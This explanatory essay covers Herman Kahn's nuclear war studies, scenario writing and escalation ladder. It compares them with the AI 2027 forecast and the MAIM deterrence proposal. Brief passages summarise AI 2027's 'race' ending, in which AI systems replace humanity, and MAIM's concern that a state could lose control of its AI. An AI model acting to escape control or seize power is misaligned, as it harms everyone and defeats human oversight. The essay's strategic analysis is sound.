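# Herman Kahn's Scenario Methods and Their Use in AI Strategy and Forecasting

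## Kahn's work at RAND and his case for studying nuclear war in detail

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was an American physicist and strategist who spent the 1950s calculating how a nuclear war might unfold and what would remain afterwards. People who work on AI strategy and forecasting discuss him because they too study a possible catastrophe that has never happened but that governments still have to make decisions about. Some see him as a model for analyzing such a catastrophe in detail, while others see him as a warning about overconfident forecasts and mistaken arms races.

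### RAND and systems analysis

The RAND Corporation, where Kahn did this work, grew out of the Second World War, when British and American commanders used scientists to study how weapons performed in the field. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes how, in 1941, British aircrews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet because a U-boat that sighted an aircraft had on average two minutes to dive. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues found from combat data that pilots could no longer locate a submarine at that depth, but could still see those caught late, at about 25 feet. The command reset the charges to 25 feet, and captured German crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

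General Henry "Hap" Arnold of the Army Air Forces did not want to lose such people to universities and industry once the war ended. He put $10 million of leftover research money into a civilian group at Douglas Aircraft in Santa Monica, California. The group was called RAND, short for "research and development". In May 1948 it became an independent non-profit corporation, working under contract to the Air Force.

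RAND's analysts soon began studying wars that had not been fought. Systems analysis, the method RAND became known for, compares whole military programmes by estimated cost and effect under stated assumptions. For example, it might compare two bomber forces, each with its bases, tankers and defences. An analyst comparing bomber forces for a war in 1965 could not check the results against combat, as Blackett could check a depth-charge setting against the next month's sinkings, so the conclusions depended far more on the assumptions.

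In the winter of 1951–52, four RAND analysts who had advance word of the hydrogen bomb laid circles of blast and burn damage over maps of cities. According to American Heritage, they found that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Jim Lipp, head of the missiles division, nearly threw up at his figures for Western Europe and left the project after three weeks. The political scientist Bernard Brodie concluded that an exchange of such weapons could only be "national suicide".

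Kahn was a physicist before he studied nuclear war. He took his first degree at the University of California, Los Angeles, and left the California Institute of Technology with a master's because he could not afford to finish a doctorate. Samuel Cohen, a fellow physicist, recruited him to RAND in 1947, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, or in 1948, according to the publisher of Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His early work there used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many random trials to estimate a quantity that is too hard to calculate directly. Physicists needed it to follow particles through shielding and weapons. He also worked on the hydrogen bomb at the Livermore laboratory until an anonymous informer denounced him to the FBI as a communist. The FBI attributed the accusation to a malicious co-worker, but Kahn never regained his clearance for that work,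 and he turned to RAND full time.

Over the decade Kahn moved from studying the physics of weapons to studying their use, and above all civil defence. When the Eisenhower administration rejected his civil defence plans, he took leave in 1959 and went on a national lecture tour. Twelve hours of those lectures, given at Princeton, supplied the material for *On Thermonuclear War*, as John Wohlstetter recounts in *Herman Kahn* (2010). In 1961 Kahn left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. There he wrote scenarios and long-range forecasts.

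### Tragic but distinguishable

Kahn thought most informed people in the West believed that no sane government would attack a country with enough thermonuclear bombs, and that the details of either side's forces therefore hardly mattered. He wrote the book to dispute this view, which in its extreme form held that any nuclear war would kill everyone. His main example was the Mainau Declaration of 1955, in which 52 Nobel laureates warned that nations unwilling to renounce force would "cease to exist". Kahn objected that the signatories did not distinguish between attacker and defender, belligerent and neutral, or Northern and Southern Hemisphere, and that they ignored degrees of damage.

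Kahn himself claimed that nuclear wars could differ enormously in outcome, depending on how the war started, what the attacker aimed at and what the defender had done beforehand. A sympathetic summary from the Hoover Institution quotes his phrase that disasters "come in very different sizes". If so, preparation matters, and a government that treats every nuclear war as the end of the world will neglect measures that could save tens of millions of people. Kahn acknowledged that many of the laureates had made or seen serious calculations, and that believers in recovery "would often have some difficulty in documenting their side".

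He put the claim into a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", for the United States:

| Dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The country had about 180 million people at the time, so the last row describes the death of nearly nine Americans in ten. Kahn's point was that the differences between the rows matter, though most people stop distinguishing between death tolls in the tens of millions. He argued that if poor planning turned a war with 40 million dead into one with 80 million, the country would have suffered a second, unnecessary disaster almost as bad as the first.

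Kahn argued that a network of civil defence shelters could cut American deaths in a nuclear war from 30 million to 10 million. By his own figures, this would shorten recovery from between ten and twenty years to five. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) stated that protecting people and industry might give the country a reasonable chance of surviving as a nation and might also increase American freedom of action. Kahn's *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958) proposed that the government start with a programme of around $500 million.

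The second benefit comes from Kahn's theory of deterrence, which held that a country could not credibly threaten war on behalf of its allies unless it could survive one. In a 1960 article, Kahn wrote that the United States needed an "alternative to peace" as long as the world had no common government. Opponents of civil defence saw a danger in preparing to survive, because a government that expects to survive may take more risks, and a rival may read shelters as preparation for an attack.

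### What the numbers rest on

In every row of Kahn's table, the number of deaths divided by the years of recovery is roughly two million, or a little less at the bottom. The table includes no level of destruction past which the economy fails to recover at all. Kahn offered the figures as illustrations. John Wohlstetter quotes him as arguing that people need quantities to communicate even intuitive notions accurately, and as saying that he had scattered words like "might" and "about" through the text to avoid false certainty. This is a fair defence of writing numbers down, but it gives no reason to think that recovery time rises smoothly with deaths, and the argument for preparing against the worst wars depends on something like that being true.

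Kahn's precedent for recovery from nuclear war was the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War. The Germans occupied territory holding 40 percent of the country's population and industry, and the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth, yet it rebuilt in six years. The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union took its losses over four years, kept its government and had an untouched hinterland to rebuild from, whereas a thermonuclear attack would do its damage in hours. *Social Effects of Nuclear War*, a journal article on attacks of 1,000 to 2,000 megatons against American cities, considered the German and Soviet recoveries and concluded that they offered no reasonable parallel. By contrast, the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in the RAND paper *Economic Recovery* (1965), expected a period of privation but thought the historical record gave no grounds for pessimism about eventual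 recovery.

Kahn was more open about his premises than his reputation suggests. He listed the optimistic assumptions behind RAND's recovery estimates, including that survivors would keep their "bourgeois" virtues, that somebody would clear bottlenecks in production, and that the effects the study had neglected would be unimportant. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Scientists did not widely debate nuclear winter, for example, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, until 1983, the year Kahn died. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, treated it as an open question whether survivors could organise themselves well enough to rebuild, however many people and factories were left. About two decades after Kahn had estimated how many years recovery would take, the report said that the issues around national recovery had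 "as yet not even been properly formulated for analysis".

The deaths column also depends on assumptions, chiefly about the size of the attack, its targets and the amount of shelter. Shuttleworth joked in *Closed System*, a review in *New Left Review*, that civil defence can of course hold casualties down, since a nuclear war on earth would kill very few people if everyone had been moved to the moon. It is nearly impossible to deny in the abstract that wars differ in outcome, but a government needs to know how much difference a programme it could actually build would make against an enemy free to build more bombs in reply.

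### The reception

*On Thermonuclear War* sold 14,000 copies in two months and some 30,000 in hardcover altogether, remarkably many for a book of more than 650 pages on nuclear war. The most famous review came from James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*. In a passage reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), he asked, "Is there really a Herman Kahn?" before calling the book "a moral tract on mass murder". The book had plenty of passages for him to criticize, such as the one on food after a war. Kahn proposed grading food from A to E by radioactivity, keeping the cleanest for children and pregnant women, and giving grade D only to people over fifty, because he reasoned that most of them would die of something else before they got cancer.

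Opponents of nuclear weapons also found uses for the book. The philosopher Bertrand Russell praised Kahn, with some malice, for vividly proving why nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. Norman Thomas, the American socialist leader, recommended him to everyone who saw universal disarmament as the only hope. *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1963) reported with disbelief that the physicist Ralph Lapp classed Kahn among the disarmers. In his lectures, Kahn's frank talk of hundreds of millions of dead also persuaded some listeners that governments should ban the bomb, which was not what he wanted. In February 1961, a student reviewer at The Harvard Crimson predicted that the book would anger nearly everyone, in ways that depended on what they already believed, and noted that it contained at least fifteen concrete proposals for arms control.

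At RAND, several colleagues complained instead that Kahn had taken their ideas without credit. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist known for his studies of vulnerable bomber bases, read a draft and told him there was only one thing to do with it: "Burn it!"

### The moral objections and Kahn's replies

Kahn answered the moral critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). In the opening chapter, which the Hudson Institute has republished in adapted form as *In Defense of Thinking*, he sorts their objections into three: nobody should think about nuclear war in a detailed and rational way; if somebody must, the military or the government should do it in secret; and if outsiders do it, they should not publish.

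Against the first, he argues that the weapons exist and that a country that maintains them is already running risks, whether or not anyone has estimated them. He compares his critics to kings who punished messengers for bad news and then blundered because they lacked information. He also concedes at the outset, in a point critics tend to overlook, that people are often better off not thinking about an evil when thinking about it will not reduce it. Repression goes too far, he writes, when it "brings danger nearer".

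Kahn answers the charge of callousness at the greatest length. Some critics suspected that a man who studied war must like it. Kahn replies that the motive is irrelevant, since a surgeon with sadistic urges may still operate well. He adds that nobody wants photographs of the patient's children on display in the operating theatre, because the surgeon's detachment serves the patient. He asks those who preferred more feeling, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He also rejects the complaint that reason is useless where leaders are irrational, arguing that an engineer can design a safe asylum by rational methods that take the inmates' irrationality into account.

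Kahn is less sure of himself on secrecy and publication. Of those who object to publishing such work, he writes, "I do not know for sure, but I think they are wrong." One objector had told him that a parent who can save only one of two children from a burning house gains nothing by agonising over the choice beforehand, least of all in front of the children. Kahn answers that a nation's options in a crisis depend on what it has prepared, and that in a democracy laymen have to decide when experts disagree. He adds that people outside official channels may have better ideas.

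The reply to the first objection works against anyone who wants no analysis at all, because the United States was choosing targets, alert levels and budgets throughout these years and would have kept doing so even if it had refused to look at the consequences. The argument from democracy is strong on how much risk to accept and weaker on technical matters. Kahn admits that nobody can judge whether to test weapons without knowing the military gains, which are secret, but maintains that people can debate many of the big problems about as well from public sources as from secret ones.

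Kahn's chapter does not answer a subtler version of the first objection. In July 1965, a critic reviewing one of his later books in The New York Review of Books suggested that people resist efforts to demystify nuclear war because they fear that a war which seems ordinary becomes more likely. Kahn's answer by then was that nations would take such risks anyway and had better understand them, and the reviewer thought it "not such a bad one". But this answer depends on a guess about whether study makes leaders more careful or bolder. Kahn had no evidence to settle that, and RAND's own report had listed greater freedom of action among the attractions of civil defence.

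The surgeon comparison justifies a cool manner in someone who already knows how to operate. Surgeons learn whether they do because their patients live or die, but Kahn had no comparable outcomes to test his estimates against. He knew that analysts "may be misled by oversimplified models or misleading assumptions", and he complained that critics seldom attacked those weaknesses, preferring to attack the enterprise itself. The complaint was fair for much of what they wrote about him. Still, a reader could accept all his replies, and agree that somebody should do this work publicly and calmly, yet have no reason to believe that 20 million deaths would mean ten years of recovery rather than fifty.

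## How Kahn built scenarios, and how AI 2027 was built

Kahn did not think calculation could settle every question about a future war. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how Kahn and his RAND colleague Irwin Mann distinguished statistical from real uncertainty in 1957. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation, such as the scatter of bombs around a target, and mathematics can handle it. Real uncertainty comes from differing assumptions and aims, such as how to weigh civilian lives against soldiers' lives, and probability calculations do not remove it. By the early 1960s, Kahn was using scenarios to deal with real uncertainty.

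Kahn's scenarios were written, hypothetical sequences of events that showed how one development could lead to another and where decisions could change the course. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, likens them to the plot outline of a play or film, which is what the word "scenario" ordinarily meant. He credits the scenarios with convincing the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes.

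### A scenario step by step

In "Some Strange Aids to Thought", a chapter of *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn explains three methods: abstract models, scenarios and war games. An abstract model reduces a situation to a few features, as physicists do, so that an analyst can define terms and see elementary principles. In a war game, people play the parties to a crisis and choose their moves turn by turn, while in a scenario the writer chooses the moves for every party.

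Kahn and Anthony Wiener later wrote that a scenario answers two questions, which Fosbrook quotes from their book *The Year 2000* (1967). How exactly might a hypothetical situation come about, step by step? And what could each actor do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along?

Kahn criticised the usual picture of nuclear war, in which both sides fire everything at once. He called this a "spasm" war. Alan Shuttleworth, reviewing the book in New Left Review in 1963, summarised one of Kahn's alternatives, a war in which the two sides trade cities. It requires a dispute that neither government will give up, and enough weapons on each side to go on destroying cities for some time. One government destroys a single city and threatens to destroy more. The other could give way or fire everything it has, but it destroys one city in return. Both governments face the same choice after each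 exchange, until one of them calls a halt. If the halt comes early enough, fewer people die than in the Second World War.

Writing the story out like this lets an analyst see what a halt would require. Both governments must still control their forces and be able to communicate. They must also care more about saving their remaining cities than about revenge. Kahn assumed this last condition would hold, and in a passage Wohlstetter reprints from the same book, he wrote that most people rank revenge below survival. A government could prepare for some of these conditions, for instance by protecting its communications, but would have little reason to if it expected every nuclear war to be a spasm.

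But the story is not evidence that leaders who had just lost a city would behave this way. Shuttleworth accepted that a limited nuclear war was possible in theory, but he thought Kahn's reputation was "largely misplaced" because Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions.

### What Kahn thought scenarios were for

Kahn (1963), in *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, listed six advantages of scenarios:

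- They draw attention to a wider range of possibilities, and discourage people from treating 1965 as if it were 1945.
- They force the analyst to deal with details that are easy to avoid in an abstract argument.
- They show how psychological, social, political and military factors affect one another, including the personalities of leaders.
- They can illustrate a principle that would get lost in the complications of a real case.
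- They can explore how a real crisis, such as Suez or Berlin, might have turned out differently.
- They can serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce.

Kahn gave an example of analysts neglecting the wider range of possibilities. He and several others, including the economist Thomas Schelling, had polled American analysts on how a thermonuclear war was most likely to start. Most put the three versions that began in a very tense crisis at the top of a list of six. Yet by Kahn's rough estimate, about 90 percent of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to the fifth item, a calculated Soviet attack in normal times, and nearly all the rest to the fourth, an accidental war in normal times. Kahn partly credited scenarios and war games with correcting this, a benefit that does not depend on any scenario coming true.

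Some critics thought scenarios were so far from reality that they were misleading and therefore dangerous. Kahn replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and asked how anyone could be sure that a story had departed from a reality that did not yet exist. People are bad at judging which futures are realistic. In December 1938, according to figures from Kahn that Wohlstetter reprints, Lloyd's of London offered odds of 32 to 1 against war in 1939. On 7 August 1939, ten of twelve European reporters predicted there would be no war, and Germany invaded Poland less than four weeks later.

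Kahn also thought that wrong details in a scenario often did little harm. An American planner in 1963 might worry that France would be an ambitious nuclear power in 1975. France might instead be weak and divided by then, but Italy or Japan could be posing many of the same problems.

Kahn also acknowledged that a scenario reflects its writer's biases, and that nobody can check it against events until its date is close, if then. His example was a story he considered standard, in which a crisis on the approaches to Berlin grows into a major war around 1970. The writer might begin with a Soviet Union that had resumed its ideological offensive, or one controlled by a military faction, and would describe Soviet forces in considerable detail. But the writer would seldom include enough about Soviet relations with Romania, or the productivity of Soviet farms, for a reader to judge whether they could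 have mattered. Kahn concluded that most scenarios fail a test of internal consistency, and even more fail a test of completeness.

Kahn's partial remedy was to construct whole "alternative world futures" first and set the stories inside them. A writer could reach such a world by extending present trends, which Kahn called the extrapolative approach, or by choosing an interesting end state and looking for a path to it from the present, which he called the syncretic approach.

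### The method reaches Shell

From 1964 the Hudson Institute sold companies a Futures Program for between $5,000 and $25,000, and IBM and Lockheed were among the first to join. The institute also advised Shell. Fosbrook recounts that in the mid-1960s Shell had built a system called Unified Planning Machinery to forecast its finances from oil well to customer, and had dropped it within five years.

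Pierre Wack, the economist who ran Shell's business environment division from 1971 to 1981, developed the company's scenario planning system with Edward Newland. Scenario planning means writing scenarios of several possible futures and testing plans against them. Wack (1985) argued that nobody can deduce a single right projection from past behaviour, and that planners should "accept uncertainty, try to understand it, and make it part of our reasoning". Shell's scenarios became famous, though Fosbrook questions their connection to the company's financial success and attributes much of their reputation to business journalism.

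### How AI 2027 was written

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI systems to speed up research on the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, and Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. During 2027 the AI systems overtake humans at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI replaces humanity, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

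The AI 2027 team first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and repeated the process. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic progress and benchmark scores. In the story, for instance, OpenBrain trains a system called Agent-1 with about 200 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

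Beyond 2026 the story depends mostly on how much AI accelerates AI research. In early 2026 OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. By January 2027 a newer system can triple the company's pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that this stage was much harder to predict, and that the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

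They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (war games) and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. The exercises could turn up moves the writers had not thought of, but they are weaker evidence of what a real government would do. Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union in a war game mostly reflects the players' private understanding of Soviet behaviour. The same is true of the Chinese leadership in an exercise set in 2027.

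The team's account of its methods does not mention Kahn, so the link is a similarity in method. Kokotajlo and colleagues do compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, and to how the US military games out a conflict over Taiwan.

In Kahn's terms, the race ending is extrapolative, since the team reports that it was not aiming for a particular ending. The slowdown ending is closer to syncretic, because the team wrote it afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It is therefore better evidence that such an outcome is conceivable than that it is likely.

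Kahn wanted scenarios to explore many paths. His escalation ladder lists steps from a dispute to all-out nuclear war, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes a description of it as "a generalized (or abstract) scenario". Even this ladder was meant to show that a crisis could take many routes. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has one main path that forks late. The team accepted this in order to be concrete, and planned to award prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

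Kahn's scenarios and AI 2027 also differ in purpose. Kahn offered his scenarios as aids to thought and, as Millett notes, treated them as hypothetical. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered their best guess and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Kahn could defend almost any failed scenario by saying that he had only wanted to stretch the imagination, but Kokotajlo and colleagues cannot, because they said they were trying to predict accurately.

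*AI 2027* also comes with separate forecasts of when the key capabilities will arrive, how fast progress will be after that, and what goals the AI systems might have. A reader who doubts a date can look up the assumptions behind it. Kahn made many calculations in other work, but in his 1963 account the main test of a scenario's plausibility was whether features of the present could reasonably continue into the future.

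Supporting models also have limits. A Hudson Institute text on forecasting warns that many quantities grow exponentially for a while and then level off, and that the analyst must try to understand when and why. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for this, and expect even a hundredfold speed-up in algorithmic research to reach diminishing returns within weeks or months. But their scenario depends on growth levelling off late enough, and past trends alone cannot show that it will.

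### The probability of a detailed story

Gary Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 persuades mostly through narrative technique. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of predictions that human-level AI is close, compares it to a thriller "crafted to look like science". He complains that the story moves to the President's briefings when it should explain how the next AI system works. He praises the appendix on superhuman coding, but says coding is only one of many things the story needs. The team chose the style deliberately and had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite its material to make it engaging.

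Marcus also calculates that if the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. He calls 5% generous, but the result depends almost entirely on that figure, since eight steps at 80% each would give 17%. The steps are also not independent, because an AI system that is good at research makes the next system more likely, so each step needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened.

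The objection holds even when each step is much more likely. In a story of ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, no single step will seem improbable to a reader. But the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, and the chance that the first three happen is only 51%.

A scenario with an 11% chance of happening can still be a best guess. If each of ten steps has two possible results, and the likelier one always has an 80% chance, there are 1,024 possible histories. The most probable is the one in which the likelier result happens every time, and no other reaches 3%. The 11% is also the chance of this particular path, and other paths may lead to the same ending. Marcus says that if one step comes late, the whole timeline moves back. Such a delay would make the dates wrong without ruling out the ending, but he counts it as a failure when he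 multiplies the probabilities.

People often confuse these probabilities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in 1982 and published the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most of the 115 participants were analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension, and 0.14% for a suspension for any reason.

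The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break seem more likely. *AI 2027* is full of such reasons, so it is likely to seem more probable to readers than it is. The experiment shows that the two estimates were inconsistent, but it doesn't show which was wrong. Forecasters who were asked only about the break may have underestimated its likelihood because they didn't think of a way it could happen. Kahn had the same worry about nuclear war, which could seem implausible simply because nobody had spelled out how it might start. Wohlstetter quotes him conceding in *On Escalation* that nobody could tell "a completely persuasive story to a hostile and skeptical audience" about how things would go wrong.

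Kokotajlo and colleagues give other reasons for being concrete. They write that working out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions let others say exactly where they disagree and check later who was right. Marcus, for example, objects in his review that Agent-2, the system of January 2027, never stops learning, which would require solving a longstanding problem in machine learning. He also doubts that the artificial training data that worked for mathematics and coding would work for subjects where nobody can verify the answers, such as the course of a drone war between India and Pakistan. He could hardly have made these objections to a general statement that AI will transform the world. This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, though it does not make any one of them more likely.

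### Testing policies with scenarios

A scenario can also test a plan, even if it isn't the most likely future. The AI Futures Project has challenged people who propose AI policies to test their proposals through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a concrete story in which the policy has to work and looking for the point where it fails. One warning sign is a plan that works only if a major government or company acts against its own incentives. The project doesn't reject a plan for this alone, since an advocate may have good reason to expect a leader to behave irrationally.

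Kahn had done something similar with arms control in *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage that Wohlstetter summarises, he traced what would happen after inspectors caught a treaty violation. The evidence would probably be ambiguous, and the violator would exploit that. If the evidence came from spies, the violator would accuse the other side of fabricating it. The violator could also claim that the other side had cheated first, or plead historical necessity. A treaty that provides only for detecting violations therefore leaves the injured government with no agreed next step.

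An agreement between the United States and China to pause AI training could be tested the same way. The story would have to include who notices that a company has resumed training, how long that takes, and who has the authority to stop it. If the pause fails in one plausible story, its designers have found something to fix, even if that story is unlikely to come true. A story in which the pause succeeds is much weaker evidence, because the writer chose both sides' moves.

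## Deterrence and the escalation ladder, from nuclear weapons to AI

Many of Kahn's scenarios depended on what would stop a government from attacking, or from escalating once a war had begun. Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected consequences too bad for the actor to accept. Kahn distinguished three kinds of deterrence and thought that nuclear weapons made at most one of them automatic, contrary to common belief.

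### Three types of deterrence

In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), Kahn classified deterrence by what a country wants to prevent and what it threatens in return.

Type I deterrence prevents a direct attack on the country itself. For example, the Soviet Union would not bomb American cities if it expected the surviving American bombers to destroy Soviet cities.

Type II deterrence uses the threat of nuclear war to prevent extreme provocations short of a direct attack, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. This is harder, because the United States would have to start a nuclear war on behalf of its allies and then suffer Soviet retaliation.

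Type III deterrence means threatening limited actions, military or otherwise, that would make aggression unprofitable. In a magazine extract from the same work, Kahn imagined the Soviets gradually squeezing the West out of Berlin. American diplomats would hint at violence but be afraid to specify it, because no specific threat of violence would be credible. Kahn thought they would do better to warn that if the Soviets took the city, a humiliated United States would roughly double its defence budget, to about $100 billion a year, and its allies would draw closer together. The Soviets would then face a much stronger opponent.

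### The Doomsday Machine

Wohlstetter lists six properties that Kahn wanted a deterrent to have. It should be frightening, inexorable (certain to follow if the enemy acts), persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. Kahn invented the Doomsday Machine to show what happens when a deterrent has nearly all of them. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage about it in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

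Herman Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine would cost perhaps $10 billion, and its only function would be to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, where no enemy could reach it, and a computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

The Doomsday Machine does very well as a Type I deterrent. It is as frightening as a deterrent can be. It is inexorable because retaliation doesn't depend on a president's resolve, and persuasive because anyone can understand the rule. By Kahn's budget figures, it would cost about a fifth of a year's American defence spending. He also thought it would minimise accidents and miscalculations, barring coding errors.

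The Doomsday Machine is not controllable. If deterrence fails, Kahn wrote, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Putting a human in charge of the trigger would not be enough, because no government would want to pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

Using a Doomsday Machine to deter lesser provocations makes it worse. Kahn imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", programmed with a criminal code that listed everything the Soviets were forbidden to do. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would presumably forbid the other side's machine.

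Kahn found that audiences unanimously rejected the Doomsday Machine. Yet many people accepted what he called a Homicide Pact, in which a failure of deterrence automatically destroys both countries. He thought the pact had milder versions of many of the same faults. In his view, it seemed less bizarre mainly because "practical men prefer being killed by the other side". Anyone who rejected the machine for lack of control therefore also had reason to worry about a policy of total retaliation.

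Two of the six properties conflict. An automatic threat is believable, but nobody can call it off when something goes wrong. Letting leaders call it off is safer, but an enemy may then doubt that they will carry it out, especially over something as ambiguous as gradual pressure on Berlin. Kahn responded by looking for threats short of destroying the world, which meant working out what lay between a quarrel and an all-out war.

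### Forty-four rungs

Kahn published an escalation ladder with 16 rungs in 1962 and expanded it to 44 in *On Escalation* (1965). In 1960 he still wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, according to Prospect, but the Cuban missile crisis suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. A reviewer in The Harvard Crimson (1965) summed up the book by amending Clausewitz to say that manipulating the risk of war had become the continuation of policy by other means.

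The 44 rungs fall into seven groups with six thresholds between them. The table follows the text in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*.

| Rungs | Group | Example | Threshold at the start of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn declarations | None |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force | Somebody "rocks the boat" |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war | People start to believe nuclear war could happen |
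| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | A few nuclear weapons used locally as a warning | Deliberate nuclear use |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Nuclear strike on an empty desert in the enemy's homeland | Attack on the homeland |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Slow destruction of the enemy's missiles and submarines | All-out war, with civilians spared where possible |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Trading cities, then "spasm" war | Cities become targets |

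Kahn put the Cuban missile crisis at rung 9, so more than three-quarters of the ladder lay above the most dangerous moment of the Cold War. He thought these upper rungs still mattered in ordinary disputes, because the fear of reaching them influenced what governments did on much lower rungs.

Thresholds matter because both sides can recognise them without negotiating. Kahn considered the threshold between using and not using nuclear weapons the clearest in a war, since it was easy to define and both convention and emotion supported it. He also thought that two or three uses would weaken it, and that such thresholds are hard to restore.

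Kahn described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking". In a limited conflict, either side could usually win by doing more, provided the other did not match the increase. Suppose the Soviet Union is winning a conventional war in Europe (rung 12), but NATO would have the advantage if both sides used a few nuclear weapons locally (rung 21). NATO can then threaten to escalate to rung 21. If Soviet leaders expect to lose there and do no better on higher rungs, they should settle, or not start the war at all. Strategists call this advantage escalation dominance.

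As Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) points out, the side that is losing at one rung has the most reason to try another, so strength at a given rung can lead an opponent to escalate as well as deter him. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Kahn warned that after a while the danger of war may look less real than the prestige at stake, and he called even slow, rung-by-rung escalation "a dangerous strategy".

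### MAIM: deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies Cold War deterrence to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper cites Kahn as a model for "thinking about the unthinkable". It also uses an escalation ladder but does not credit the ladder to him.

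Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it looks like a bid for dominance. The most likely trigger is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research so fast that one country might reach superintelligence well before the others. Rivals would have reason to fear this because the leading state could lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else.

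The possible responses rise in steps:

1. **Espionage:** spies read developers' messages and break into their devices and facilities.
2. **Covert sabotage:** hackers or insiders tamper with training data, quietly degrade a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattack:** the attacker deletes code or disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attack:** missiles or saboteurs hit data centres or the power plants that supply them.
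5. **Broader hostilities:** the attacker strikes many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such defences, just as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They also recommend putting large data centres far from cities.

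For any of this to work, each state must know which projects its rivals are running and whether a given data centre is building a dangerous new system or just serving customers. It must also be able to recognise sabotage, so that it does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to supply much of this information, and say that one unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a site's code and report only whether the site is following the rules.

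### MAIM against Kahn's six properties

MAIM does best on cost, because a cyberattack is very cheap compared with the project it would ruin. MAIM is also far more controllable than the Doomsday Machine, at least on the lower steps, because people choose each response and can stop. That advantage shrinks once the responses include physical attacks, since a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country puts both sides on Kahn's original escalation ladder.

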